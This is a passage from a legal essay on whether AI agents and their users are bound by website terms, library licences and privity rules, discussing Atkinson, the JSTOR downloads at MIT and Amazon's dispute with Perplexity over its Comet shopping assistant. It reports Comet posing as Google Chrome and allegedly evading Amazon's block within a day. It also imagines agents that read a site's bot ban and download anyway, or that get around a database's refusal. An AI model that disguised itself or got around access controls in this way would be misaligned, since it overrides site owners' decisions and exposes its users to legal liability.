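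Atkinson's claim is more convincing for today's AI agents than for the crawlers he had in mind. Cairo's program could not read the terms, but an agent built on a language model can open them, write in its working notes that the site bans automated downloads, and download anyway. A deployer that keeps those notes has a weak claim that it had no notice. It is less clear that the user had notice. Atkinson's scrapers work for one company, but a consumer's agent has a deployer that chose its tools and a user who chose its task, and the user may see only the finished result. A court might treat the student as knowing everything the agent read on her behalf if it saw the software as similar to a human assistant, or attribute that knowledge only to the deployer if it saw the software as the deployer's tool.

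By the logic of the apple stand, terms that an agent reads halfway through a job could cover only the pages it takes afterwards.

A deployer might try to avoid having notice of the terms by programming its bot to skip the terms page. Atkinson answers that nobody can avoid a page without knowing that it exists, so the instruction itself shows that the deployer had notice. This seems right for a company that wrote the rule in order to stay ignorant, since it would be odd for the law to reward that. But the instruction shows only that the deployer expects websites in general to have terms. *Nguyen* held that this expectation was not enough to give a consumer notice, though the court in *DHI* thought it might be enough for a business. Many agents also miss the terms without being told to avoid them. An agent looking for train times goes to the timetable, and its failure to open a legal page on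 the way is no evidence that anyone wanted it to avoid the terms.

For bots that never reach the terms, Atkinson relies instead on inquiry notice. If a bright banner on every page announced that terms applied, a human visitor could not claim ignorance, so a company should not be able to claim it by sending a bot. He also treats a block in robots.txt as a clue, because a site that blocks bots there probably bans them in its terms too, and a deployer that ignores the block should check the terms. The absence of a block is little evidence that a site allows bots. Many site owners have never heard of robots.txt, and Atkinson sees no reason to presume that they consent.

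He calls any softer treatment of software "GenAI exceptionalism". His insistence on equal treatment is the best part of the argument, but it also limits the conclusion. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a person with inquiry notice is not bound until she does something that unambiguously shows assent. If a bot's deployer should have at least the same duties as a human visitor, it is hard to see why it should have more.

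### When reading costs seconds

Another reason to hold AI agents to terms that people may ignore is that an agent can read a long set of terms in seconds. Nobody reads every privacy policy, which would take a person more than 200 hours a year by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's 2008 estimate. *Consumer and Online Licensing*, a textbook chapter on these contracts, notes that even John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, has admitted to not reading such terms. If people are excused because reading the terms is too much to ask, the excuse seems to lapse once they send an agent that can read them with little effort.

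The law has never offered that excuse as broadly as the argument assumes. Preston (2015) complains in *Please Note* that courts enforce online terms against consumers without any evidence that they knowingly assented, provided they had some notice that a contract existed, and that courts set a low standard for that notice. The time it takes to read terms matters mainly to inquiry notice, which depends on what a reasonably careful person would do. A careful person does not follow every grey link at the foot of every page, because that would take too long. If her agent can follow one in two seconds, perhaps she should have it look, at least before a job that site owners commonly prohibit, such as copying a thousand pages.

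This is a good argument for looking at the terms, but it doesn't establish that the terms then bind. The time it takes to read a contract is only one of the reasons people give for not being held to it. Kar and Radin, for instance, objected that boilerplate never formed part of what the parties told each other, and reading faster does not change that. An agent can also read the terms without understanding them. Imperial and colleagues found that agents that fetched the terms were no more likely to comply with them, and that most violations came from misreading or disregarding the text.

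The argument could also give companies a reason to sell agents that don't read terms. If users face contract claims only when their agents read the terms, careful users will be worse off than careless ones. Atkinson's rule against deliberate avoidance would cover the most blatant attempts to design agents this way. A better answer is to expect every agent doing the same job to search for terms equally thoroughly, whether or not its maker built it to do so.

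This argument does not extend to terms that cannot be found. A person on inquiry notice is responsible for what a reasonable inquiry would have turned up. If the contract sits in a filing cabinet at a picture agency, an agent cannot learn what it says, however fast it reads. At most, the agent has notice that some agreement probably exists. Treating that notice as acceptance would bind people to whatever the contract said, including terms that no sensible person would have guessed. Other terms are not posted, but somebody would disclose them if asked. Asking means waiting a day or two for an email, which may be reasonable before a large download but absurd before a single article.

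### Article 201

On this view, the student owes nothing for the first 200 articles because, like the first apple, they came without any sign that she had reason to notice. When the database refuses the next request, her agent learns that someone limits access, though the refusal states no terms that she could accept. A careful person would then stop and look for the terms. The agent could check the library's database page and its electronic resources policy within seconds, and if neither stated any terms, it could suggest that she email a librarian.

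If a student had read a notice like UBC Library's, which gave the limit per session, and her agent then found a way around the refusal, she would be in much the same position as Verio, especially if the library had made its limits a condition of using the login. By continuing, she would accept the library's terms, because the library was offering her access. Notice of the publisher's contract with the university does not make that contract an offer to her.

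If the search turns up nothing and the librarian does not know of the download limit, the student is not bound by it, because supporters of this view have never held people to terms that a reasonable search would miss. Atkinson also wants to exempt non-profit organisations whose main work is scientific research from strict enforcement. This might protect a university laboratory that ran its own agent, but it would not obviously protect the AI company that runs the student's agent.

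## The view that a contract stops at its parties, and the laws that reach outsiders

Knowing about a contract does not make anyone a party to it. Suppose two households agree that nobody on their street will play music after nine. Each can hold the other to the promise, but the family next door may play the piano at ten, even if they have read the agreement. The family must still obey the town's noise rules, because those apply to everyone.

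Some people apply the same distinction to AI agents. They think a publisher's licence with a university puts no duty on a student who uses the database, so neither she nor her agent needs to check its terms. The two need only obey the laws that protect the articles against everyone, such as copyright.

### Benefits and burdens

Privity has two halves, one about a contract's benefits and one about its burdens. The famous English cases concern benefits.

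In July 1855 William Guy and John Tweddle agreed in writing to pay £200 and £100 to Tweddle's son, who had married Guy's daughter. Their agreement gave him "full power to sue" them for the money. Guy died without paying, and his son-in-law sued the executor. In the High Court's *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861), the judges ruled against him because he had given nothing in return for Guy's promise, which lawyers call giving no *consideration*. Justice Crompton thought it "a monstrous proposition" that someone could be a party to a contract when suing on it but not when being sued.

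In the second case, *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co Ltd v Selfridge & Co Ltd* (1915), Dunlop had sold tyres to a wholesaler, Dew, on condition that Dew's trade customers promise in writing to keep to Dunlop's list prices. The department store Selfridge signed such a promise to Dew and agreed to pay Dunlop a penalty for every breach. It then supplied a tyre to a Captain Jameson at 7.5 percent below the list price. Dunlop sued, and the House of Lords ruled against it. Lord Haldane called it a fundamental principle that outsiders to a contract cannot sue on it, and the judges agreed that Dunlop had in any case given Selfridge nothing in return for its promise. Lord Dunedin reluctantly agreed with the result, complaining that the law let a person "snap his fingers at a bargain deliberately made".

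Selfridge escaped liability because it had made its promise to someone else. The student has made no promise to anyone, so her position is stronger.

Critics said the rule created a legal "black hole", according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press. The outsider who had lost money could not sue, while the party who could sue recovered little because it had lost nothing. Parliament responded with the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, under which William Tweddle would probably have collected his £200. An outsider whom the contract identifies may now enforce a term if the contract says he may, or if the term is meant to benefit him and nothing shows that the parties wanted to keep him from enforcing it.

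American courts let outsiders enforce contracts much earlier. In *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), a man named Holly owed Lawrence $300. Holly lent Fox the same amount, and Fox promised to repay it to Lawrence. New York's highest court let Lawrence sue Fox. American law now generally allows such claims by people whom the parties intended to benefit, but not by people who merely happen to gain.

Neither reform lets two parties impose a duty on an outsider. The 1999 Act created an exception for benefits, but LexisNexis' *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* notes that the Act did not abolish privity. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a cook had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer, and the company argued that this limited what the federal agency for workplace discrimination could claim for him in court. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument: "It goes without saying that a contract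 cannot bind a nonparty."

There is a good reason to let an outsider sue on a contract without letting anyone sue the outsider on it, though Crompton might have disliked such a law. If strangers had the power to impose a duty on people, those people could not turn it down as they can a benefit.

### Why two strangers cannot legislate for a third

A contract is a form of private lawmaking, and it has authority because the people it binds made it. Parliament can bind people who never agreed, but it debates in public, publishes the result and faces voters afterwards. A licence that a publisher and a university negotiate in private has none of those safeguards. If it could bind a student, any two people could bind any third, and they would have good reason to shift the burdens of their bargain onto someone who had no say in it.

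The rule also leaves the publisher with plenty of protection. It can charge the university more, require it to control who logs in, or cut off access. The university accepted the publisher's terms in exchange for the articles, so it is reasonable to expect the university to make sure people follow them.

A closely related rule limits property rights, which bind everyone, to a few standard forms, such as full ownership and the lease. The parties to a contract, by contrast, can promise each other almost anything. Merrill and Smith's *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000) explains this difference in economic terms, by the cost of finding out what other people's rights are.

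They imagine a hundred people who each own a watch. One of them, A, wants to sell B the right to use his watch on Mondays. The law lets A and B make that contract, but it does not let them create a Monday right that would bind whoever later acquired the watch. If it did, and people learned that someone had sold such a right, A's own buyers would pay less for his watch, and he would take that into account before selling the right. But anyone buying one of the other ninety-nine watches would also have to check whether its Monday right had been sold, and A and B would bear none of that burden.

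The reasoning goes back at least to *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834). The buyers of an ironworks had promised, for themselves and all later owners, to get their limestone from one quarry and ship it on one railway. Lord Brougham accepted that people could bind themselves in this way, but he refused to let the promise bind later owners, because if owners could attach any duty they liked to land, nobody could know which duties came with a plot.

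Rights against everyone must be simple and visible because everyone has to learn them, while contract terms can be as intricate as the parties like because only the parties need to know them. Elsevier's rules on robots, closed AI tools and "reasonable" portions are tolerable in a document for the university's lawyers and librarians, but they would be a serious nuisance if every reader had to find and understand them, especially since another library's licence may differ.

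AI agents weaken this argument somewhat, because it depends on how hard it is to find out which restrictions apply. Merrill and Smith accept that standard forms have a drawback, since they frustrate people who want an unusual arrangement. If every article carried a label that software could read in a moment, there would be less reason to insist on simple rules. But the restrictions at issue here have no such label, and the argument from consent would hold even if they did.

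### Conditions that try to travel with goods

Sellers have often attached conditions to an object to try to bind everyone who later owns it. Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, compares these conditions to *servitudes*, the restrictions that can bind successive owners of a piece of land. She sorts the objections to them into three groups: later owners may not know about or understand a restriction, it may outlast its purpose, and it may harm people outside the original deal. Public registers have eased the first concern for land, but there is no general register for goods.

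A label on the box could give buyers notice of conditions, as a register does. In 1858 an English court was willing to hold people to conditions on goods if they knew about them, but later courts were not. The tobacco company Taddy printed minimum prices on its packets, along with a statement that anyone who accepted the goods was making a contract with Taddy. A retailer, Sterious, knew about the notices but bought some packets from a wholesaler and sold them for less. In *Taddy v. Sterious* (1904), the court ruled for the retailer, saying that "[c]onditions of this kind do not run with goods".

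Taddy's case against Sterious directly challenges the idea that notice is enough to bind someone. Sterious knew the terms and went ahead, just as Verio did when it kept querying Register.com's database. The best way to reconcile the two cases is by who supplied the goods. Verio took its data directly from Register.com, which could have refused to supply it, whereas Sterious bought from a wholesaler after Taddy had already sold the goods and could no longer withhold them.

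American publishers tried to get the same result through copyright. Bobbs-Merrill printed a notice in a novel that the retail price was one dollar and that it would treat a cheaper sale as infringement. Macy's sold copies for 89 cents. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the Supreme Court held that copyright let the publisher control the first sale of each copy, but not the price at which a later owner resold it. Patent owners did better at first. In 1912 the Court enforced a label that required a copying machine's owner to buy the manufacturer's ink and paper, but it overruled that decision five years later.

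The Supreme Court applied the rule more recently in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties, refilled them and resold them. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whatever the customer had promised. Lexmark might sue a customer for breaking the contract, but it could not use patent law to enforce the restriction against the refillers. The Court worried that ordinary trade would suffer otherwise, since a garage that repairs and resells used cars could hardly operate if every parts maker kept patent rights in the parts it had sold.

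The law professor Christina Mulligan has used Merrill and Smith's theory to defend the stricter rule for goods, according to a review in Jotwell. The theory seems to fit, because a house buyer can pay a lawyer to search the register, but nobody will do that for a toner cartridge.

These cases only partly support the view. Most of the early ones involved price-fixing, and Van Houweling concedes that it is hard to tell whether judges objected to conditions on goods in general or only to price-fixing. The cases also protect people who own an object. The student's agent makes a new copy of an article with every download, rather than buying one the publisher has already sold, and copyright law does not let the buyer of one book print another. Van Houweling also points out that software companies have achieved much of what Taddy wanted by making each new user click "I agree", although she thinks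 some of the old worries about servitudes apply even more strongly to those terms.

### Five routes to an outsider

Someone outside a contract can still be liable under other laws because of what the contract says. These laws differ most in what the outsider must know to be liable.

| Route | What the claimant must show | What the outsider must know |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing breach of contract | A party broke the contract, and the outsider intentionally got that party to do so | That the contract exists and that the act would break it; deliberately avoiding the answer counts as knowing |
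| Breach of confidence | The information was confidential, and the outsider used or disclosed it without permission despite a duty to keep it confidential | That the information was confidential; clear signs are enough |
| Trade secrets (US) | The information was valuable because it was secret, its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and the outsider wrongly acquired, used or disclosed it | Knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly or had a duty to protect it |
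| Estoppel from taking a contract's benefits (US) | The outsider exploited the contract and benefited directly from it | That the contract exists |
| Copyright | The outsider copied protected work without permission, and no exception applies | Nothing, though knowledge can affect the damages |

**Inducing breach of contract.** The opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre for a season. Frederick Gye, who ran a rival theatre, offered her more money. In *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), the court held that Lumley could sue Gye for knowingly persuading her to break her promise, even though Gye had promised Lumley nothing.

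More than 150 years later, in *OBG v. Allan* (2007), the House of Lords held that such a person is liable only if he actually realises that he is causing a breach. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have realised it, although someone who suspects the truth and decides not to ask counts as knowing. One of the cases decided with *OBG* concerned De Winter, an investor who had financed a property deal by two men who owed their employer a duty not to compete with it. He knew about their jobs and had asked whether there was a conflict, but they assured him there was none. He was not liable because he honestly believed them.

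This route fits Merrill and Smith's theory well, since it doesn't require anyone to search for other people's contracts. It applies only to people who already know about a contract or are avoiding the knowledge. It also requires that one of the parties actually break the contract. (Whether it can be wrong to help someone break a promise when no court would object is a separate, moral question.)

AI companies have more reason than students to worry about being sued for interfering with other people's contracts. MDY sold a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, although players had agreed with the game's owner, Blizzard, not to use bots. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit sent back for trial Blizzard's claim that MDY had wrongfully interfered with those contracts. A company could face a similar claim if it sells a shopping agent for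 use on sites and knows that their terms ban such agents. Privity would not protect the company, because the claim does not depend on it having agreed to anything.

**Confidence and trade secrets.** English law can impose a duty of confidence on a stranger who has no contract with anyone involved. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), Lord Goff gave the example of a passer-by who picks up an obviously confidential document after an electric fan blows it out of a window into a crowded street. The passer-by can see that the document is confidential. In *Vestergaard v. Bestnet* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a businesswoman was not liable for her company's use of another firm's secrets, because she had not known that the company was using them.

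American trade secret law is stricter, because someone who had "reason to know" can be liable even if they did not actually know. It can also protect a collection whose separate parts are public. Compulife let anyone look up individual quotes by hand in its database of life insurance prices, and its competitors used a bot to obtain millions of them. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit said that taking so many could be improper even though the individual quotes were public.

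**Estoppel** stops people from claiming the good parts of a contract while rejecting the rest. In *International Paper v. Schwabedissen* (2000), the buyer of an industrial saw sued the manufacturer, relying on promises in the manufacturer's contract with a distributor. The Fourth Circuit held the buyer to the arbitration clause in the same contract. A student who logs in does less than this buyer, who went to court to enforce the contract.

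**Copyright.** Copyright is the easiest route to miss, because the contract matters only as a source of permission. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains, on terms that required anyone who passed it on to credit the authors and describe any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without following those terms. Katzer argued that he had at most broken a promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the terms were *conditions* of the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them was copying without permission and could be infringing copyright.

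A licence can also contain *covenants*, which are promises that do not limit the permission it grants. Someone who breaks one may owe damages for breach of contract but has not infringed copyright. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit treated Blizzard's ban on bots as a covenant, partly because playing with a bot did not involve the kind of copying that copyright controls.

The distinction exposes a weakness in the privity view. Even if a licence puts no duties on an outsider, it doesn't give her unlimited permission. If a tenant may use a garden only until dusk, a guest who stays later breaks no promise to the landlord, but she can't claim that the tenant gave her the right to stay. Similarly, the publisher's licence puts no duties on the student, but she may be relying on it for permission every time her agent makes a copy.

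### The JSTOR downloads at MIT

The best-documented case involving an outsider to a library licence began in September 2010, when JSTOR, a non-profit archive of scholarly journals, noticed that someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had downloaded more than 450,000 articles in one night. *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013), a review for MIT's president, describes the case. The person turned out to be Aaron Swartz, a 24-year-old programmer and activist. He was not a student or employee of MIT, but he had joined its network as a guest, and at the time any computer on that network could open JSTOR.

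MIT's licence with JSTOR did not allow anyone to download entire issues of a journal. It required MIT to make "reasonable efforts" to protect the database and to report misuse, but Swartz had not signed it. JSTOR therefore did what the privity view would recommend and put pressure on MIT, its customer. In October it blocked the whole campus for three days after a second burst of downloads brought down several of its servers. MIT's libraries handled 65 cases of excessive use that academic year, usually by sending a warning email, and this was almost always enough. It did not work on Swartz, who had registered as a guest with a temporary email address. He disguised his activity and collected about 4.3 million more articles between late November and his arrest on 6 January 2011.

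JSTOR also had its own terms, which it normally showed in a window before each download and asked the reader to accept. Swartz's program skipped that step. During the first night, JSTOR sent his computer a page headed "Access Suspended", with a message that the downloading appeared to exceed its terms and a request to review them. JSTOR addressed these terms directly to the visitor, so they did not depend on MIT's licence. The judges in the Register.com case disagreed on the question this raises, whether a visitor in his position accepts the terms by continuing.

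JSTOR settled with Swartz in June 2011 without suing him, so no court ruled on a claim by JSTOR. He handed over the data and paid $26,500, of which only $1,500 was for damages. The publishers owned the copyright in the articles, so JSTOR itself would have had trouble suing him for infringement.

Federal prosecutors charged Swartz anyway, with wire fraud and offences under the main US computer intrusion law, although JSTOR told them it would prefer no charges. Those laws apply to everyone, whatever they have signed. But even under those laws, MIT's own rules mattered. The reviewers asked five members of MIT's technical staff whether Swartz had been authorised to use its network, and their answers ranged from "Probably yes" to no. He died by suicide in January 2013, before the case came to trial.

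The case supports the privity view of the licence, which gave JSTOR a claim on MIT's cooperation but no obvious claim against a guest. It also shows that when a contract can't be enforced against the person responsible, much of the harm can fall on other people. The whole campus lost access to JSTOR for three days. MIT then stopped guests from opening it on their own computers, so visitors who had done nothing wrong had to use machines in the library.

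### The student's agent before and after it learns of the licence

The student is in a much better position than Swartz because she belongs to the university, uses her own login and wants articles on one drug. Suppose first that her agent knows nothing about the licence and has just received the refusal after 200 articles.

Most of the laws in the table do not apply to her. She cannot induce the breach of a contract she does not know about, and estoppel also requires that knowledge. The articles are not confidential, since the publisher sells them to libraries worldwide. The refusal does make it more likely that some agreement exists. If the agent's deployer had told it never to investigate such messages so that the deployer could stay ignorant, a court might treat the deployer as knowing what it had avoided learning. That rule would not cover an agent that simply didn't think of a licence.

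Copyright applies from the first download, because infringement requires no knowledge. The Irish agreement lets users download a "reasonable portion" of the material, which looks like a limit on the permission. Copies beyond that limit may therefore infringe copyright, unless the articles are open access and anyone may copy them, or an exception for research or fair use applies. The ban on robots is harder to classify. It resembles Blizzard's ban on bots, but a robot that downloads articles makes copies, and a court could decide that the ban limits the permission to copy. In that case, even copying the first 200 articles might infringe.

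If the copies pass through the AI company's servers, a court might treat the company as making copies too. The library's licence almost certainly doesn't give the company permission to do that, so it would have to rely on fair use or another exception.

If the agent searches the library's website and learns that a licence exists, but not what it says, the student's position changes little. She knows there is a contract, but not that another download would break it. If she could easily find out and tells the agent not to look because she suspects the answer, she comes closer to the deliberate ignorance that *OBG* treated as knowledge.

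Finally, suppose the agent finds the licence and tells her that it bans robots. She now has the knowledge that the first route requires, but that route also requires her to have caused someone who signed the contract to break it. Under the Irish agreement, a student's misuse does not by itself make the university liable, so if she carries on, the publisher would struggle to show that she had induced the university to break its contract. The publisher would have a much better case if she persuaded a librarian to lift the block for a project they both knew the licence prohibited.

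The estoppel argument becomes a little stronger because she now knows about the contract that gives her access, but it is still a stretch. Her knowledge could increase any damages for copyright infringement. American courts can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work in some cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An award near those sums is unlikely for a student's coursework, but she would struggle to plead an honest mistake after reading the terms. Separate laws against bypassing technical locks could also apply if her agent found a way around the refusal.

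On this view, the agent has no duty to look for the publisher's contract, and finding it would not mean the student had promised to follow its terms. But the agent has a reason to ask what she has permission to copy, and the contract may contain the answer, even though she is otherwise free to ignore it.

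## The view that the agent may do whatever its user may do

Some people think an AI agent has no duties of its own to the websites it visits. On their view, the user is the one acting when she uses an agent, so the agent has her permissions and her limits. They compare the agent to a pair of glasses. A woman who may read the newspapers in a café may read them through her glasses, without a separate agreement about the glasses.

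Perplexity defended this view when Amazon objected to its shopping agent. In a blog post that Sneos (2025) reproduces, the company wrote that an AI assistant "has exactly the same permissions you have". It has also argued that fetching a page for a user is not crawling, according to Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot*. A website may have trouble telling the agent from the user. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that an agent with a user's passwords and cookies, the small files that keep her logged in, is "basically the user".

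### The case for delegation

Pattison and colleagues develop the view most fully. Their principle of *delegation* is that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised, so there should be a strong presumption against blocking that agent. They argue that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own. For example, a relative may decide on an unconscious patient's treatment, and a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient's authority. They also compare the agent to a browser, which a website should not choose for its visitors.

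One objection is that businesses may forbid human delegates, so they should be able to forbid software too. A gym, for example, can stop a member from lending her card to her brother. Pattison and colleagues reply that a human delegate may get something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer.

That explains the gym's rule but not every rule of this kind. A cinema can refuse to admit a ticket holder's camera, although the camera does not take the place of a paying customer. The company behind an agent may also benefit from a visit, for instance by collecting training data. Pattison and colleagues accept that such collection would go beyond what the user had delegated, and that a site may act against copyright infringement. So their reply shows that a site needs a better reason to object to an agent than that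 the agent is not the user, but sites often have such a reason.

Two further principles deal with those objections. *Transparency* requires websites to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. If the user could have browsed anonymously, her agent may declare that someone has authorised it without naming her. *Proportional restriction* allows a site to restrict agents only in response to concrete risks, which incidents or safety tests might reveal. A restriction must pass three tests:

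1. it is well suited to achieving its aim,
2. no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim, and
3. its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose a ticket seller wants to stop bots from buying every seat at a concert. Banning all agents might work, but a limit of four tickets per customer could work as well and would still let a fan send her agent. The ban would therefore fail the second test. Pattison and colleagues count server costs, fraud and other people's privacy among the legitimate reasons for restrictions. They also accept that some places, such as support groups, may need to remain for humans only. They reject restrictions that trap customers' data or protect a site's own agent from competition.

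Pattison and colleagues are less sympathetic to websites that would lose advertising income. They argue that users may already block advertisements, and that an agent that ignores them has the same effect. In future, agents could make tiny payments for articles, since software can decide whether a page is worth two cents without taking the user's time. But a small newspaper might close before such payments arrived. Pattison and colleagues concede that sites could restrict agents on grounds of cost in the meantime, which would let many publishers keep their blocks.

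These principles are proposals. American law imposes no general duty on a company to help its competitors, and Pattison and colleagues say they want the law to change.

### Comet in Amazon's shop

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When she asks it to find batteries on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that only her own browser communicates with Amazon.

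In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) traced the companies' dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. By his account, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was using customers' own accounts, and that Comet was identifying itself as Google Chrome.

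Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves. They also prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools", according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Amazon told Perplexity about its rules and, on 19 August, put up a technical barrier. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

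Much of the argument concerned the *user-agent string*, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself to a website. Perplexity would not use it to reveal the assistant, and Amazon had said it would block the assistant if it did. Under the principles of Pattison and colleagues, both companies would probably have to change their conduct. Comet would have to identify itself, and Amazon would need a good reason to turn it away. The two duties depend on each other, because a company has little incentive to identify its agent if every site then blocks it.

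Some of Amazon's reasons were better than others. Kaba complained that the assistant might miss the best price or fail to add an item to an existing delivery, but a customer may choose to use a mediocre assistant. He also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet and steal data. This concern is more serious because a hijacking might harm other people.

### Who entered Amazon's computers

Amazon based its case on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Perplexity answered with a version of the delegation view. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages was the user's, because the assistant acted at her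 direction.

On 9 March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the court found the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later.

The trial court's approach had support in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures had used people's Facebook accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out even though his friend let him use the box. The comparison seriously challenges the delegation view because it makes access depend on the bank's permission as well as the friend's.

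In its ruling of 4 August, the Ninth Circuit did not reject that reasoning, but noted that *Power Ventures* had mainly concerned authorisation and asked instead who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person, and the court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using it, and Perplexity had not itself entered Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. Atkinson also regards bots as tools but attributes their actions to the deployer, so calling an agent a tool does not settle whose tool it is.

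The court took its definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had accepted money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that, despite his improper purpose, he had not broken the CFAA, because he had not entered any part of the computer that was closed to him. It worried that treating every breach of a website's terms as a crime would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", as quoted in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. In hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit then held that collecting data from public pages was probably not access "without authorization", since anyone could open them.

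Comet's assistant went behind a login, where *hiQ* offers less support. In the August ruling, the judges found only that Perplexity was probably not the one that entered, not that agents have permission to do so. They also noted that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability, and they read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade them either. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), they reasoned that customers who chose the assistant would blame it, rather than Amazon, for a poor shopping experience.

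### The claims that remain

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as protection for people who build tools that let others use websites in new ways. The protection is narrow, though. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' statement that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley adds that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

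The judges also left contract law available to Amazon, writing in a footnote that it could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Eric Goldman asks, in comments on McCarthy's post, what this means for those users. If the customer is the one visiting Amazon, she is also the one who accepted its Conditions of Use, and Amazon could accuse her of breaking them. The delegation view therefore protects the AI company partly by making its customer responsible.

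This view may not completely protect the company that supplies the agent. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which he understands had supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce seats. Amazon might also claim that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts. Perplexity could hardly deny knowing about the terms after Kaba's letter.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that Amazon had just begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, with a pop-up stating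 that unauthorised AI agents violate its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Supporters of delegation would compare it to a friend who picks up one diner's order. Neither comparison fits perfectly, because Muse shops for one person at a time, but the company that owns it can have it shop for millions of people.

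### Terms that only the agent has met

If an agent is merely a means for its user to act, the user may also be responsible for the terms it accepts. Suppose she asks it to book a hotel room, and it ticks a box agreeing to a €100 cancellation fee. The hotel will say that she agreed to the fee, even though she never saw the box.

American law helps the hotel because software can form a contract that no person has reviewed. This rule appears in section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Its drafters explained that the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine. But the hotel must still show that the software was acting for her, and ordinary contract law determines which terms she accepted.

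In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A hotel that hid a €2,000 membership in text that only software would read could not easily hold the user to it.

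These rules can leave a user with more obligations than she would have taken on herself. If her agent accepts the terms in a pop-up that she would have closed, she could return to the site herself a month later and break a condition that only her agent had seen.

People who hold the delegation view have to accept that an agent's promises bind its user, since they treat its visit as hers. They can still say that delegation has limits. Someone who sends an assistant out for milk has not authorised him to sign a two-year contract with the dairy, and the dairy should realise that. Similarly, an agent might accept routine booking terms but should show its user anything that would cost her money or restrict her later.

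### Five thousand articles in an hour

A restaurant that offers all you can eat for €20 bases its price on how much people can eat. The offer does not entitle a diner to fill a refrigerated truck with food. The owner never wrote down a limit because diners' appetites had always limited how much they took.

Many permissions online have the same kind of unwritten limit. A student who may read any article in a database would need more than 800 hours to read 5,000 of them at ten minutes each. An agent might download them all in an hour. Her permission to read may not cover that, and the publisher may never have considered the question.

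Pattison and colleagues allow for this point by distinguishing agents that do what their users could do from agents that work on a scale no person could match. They defend delegation within limits that would also constrain the user. Platforms have told them that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. They reply that companies collecting training data cause far more of the load, by one estimate as much as 32 times the traffic of users' agents at its peak in 2025. They add that their principles would not protect those companies.

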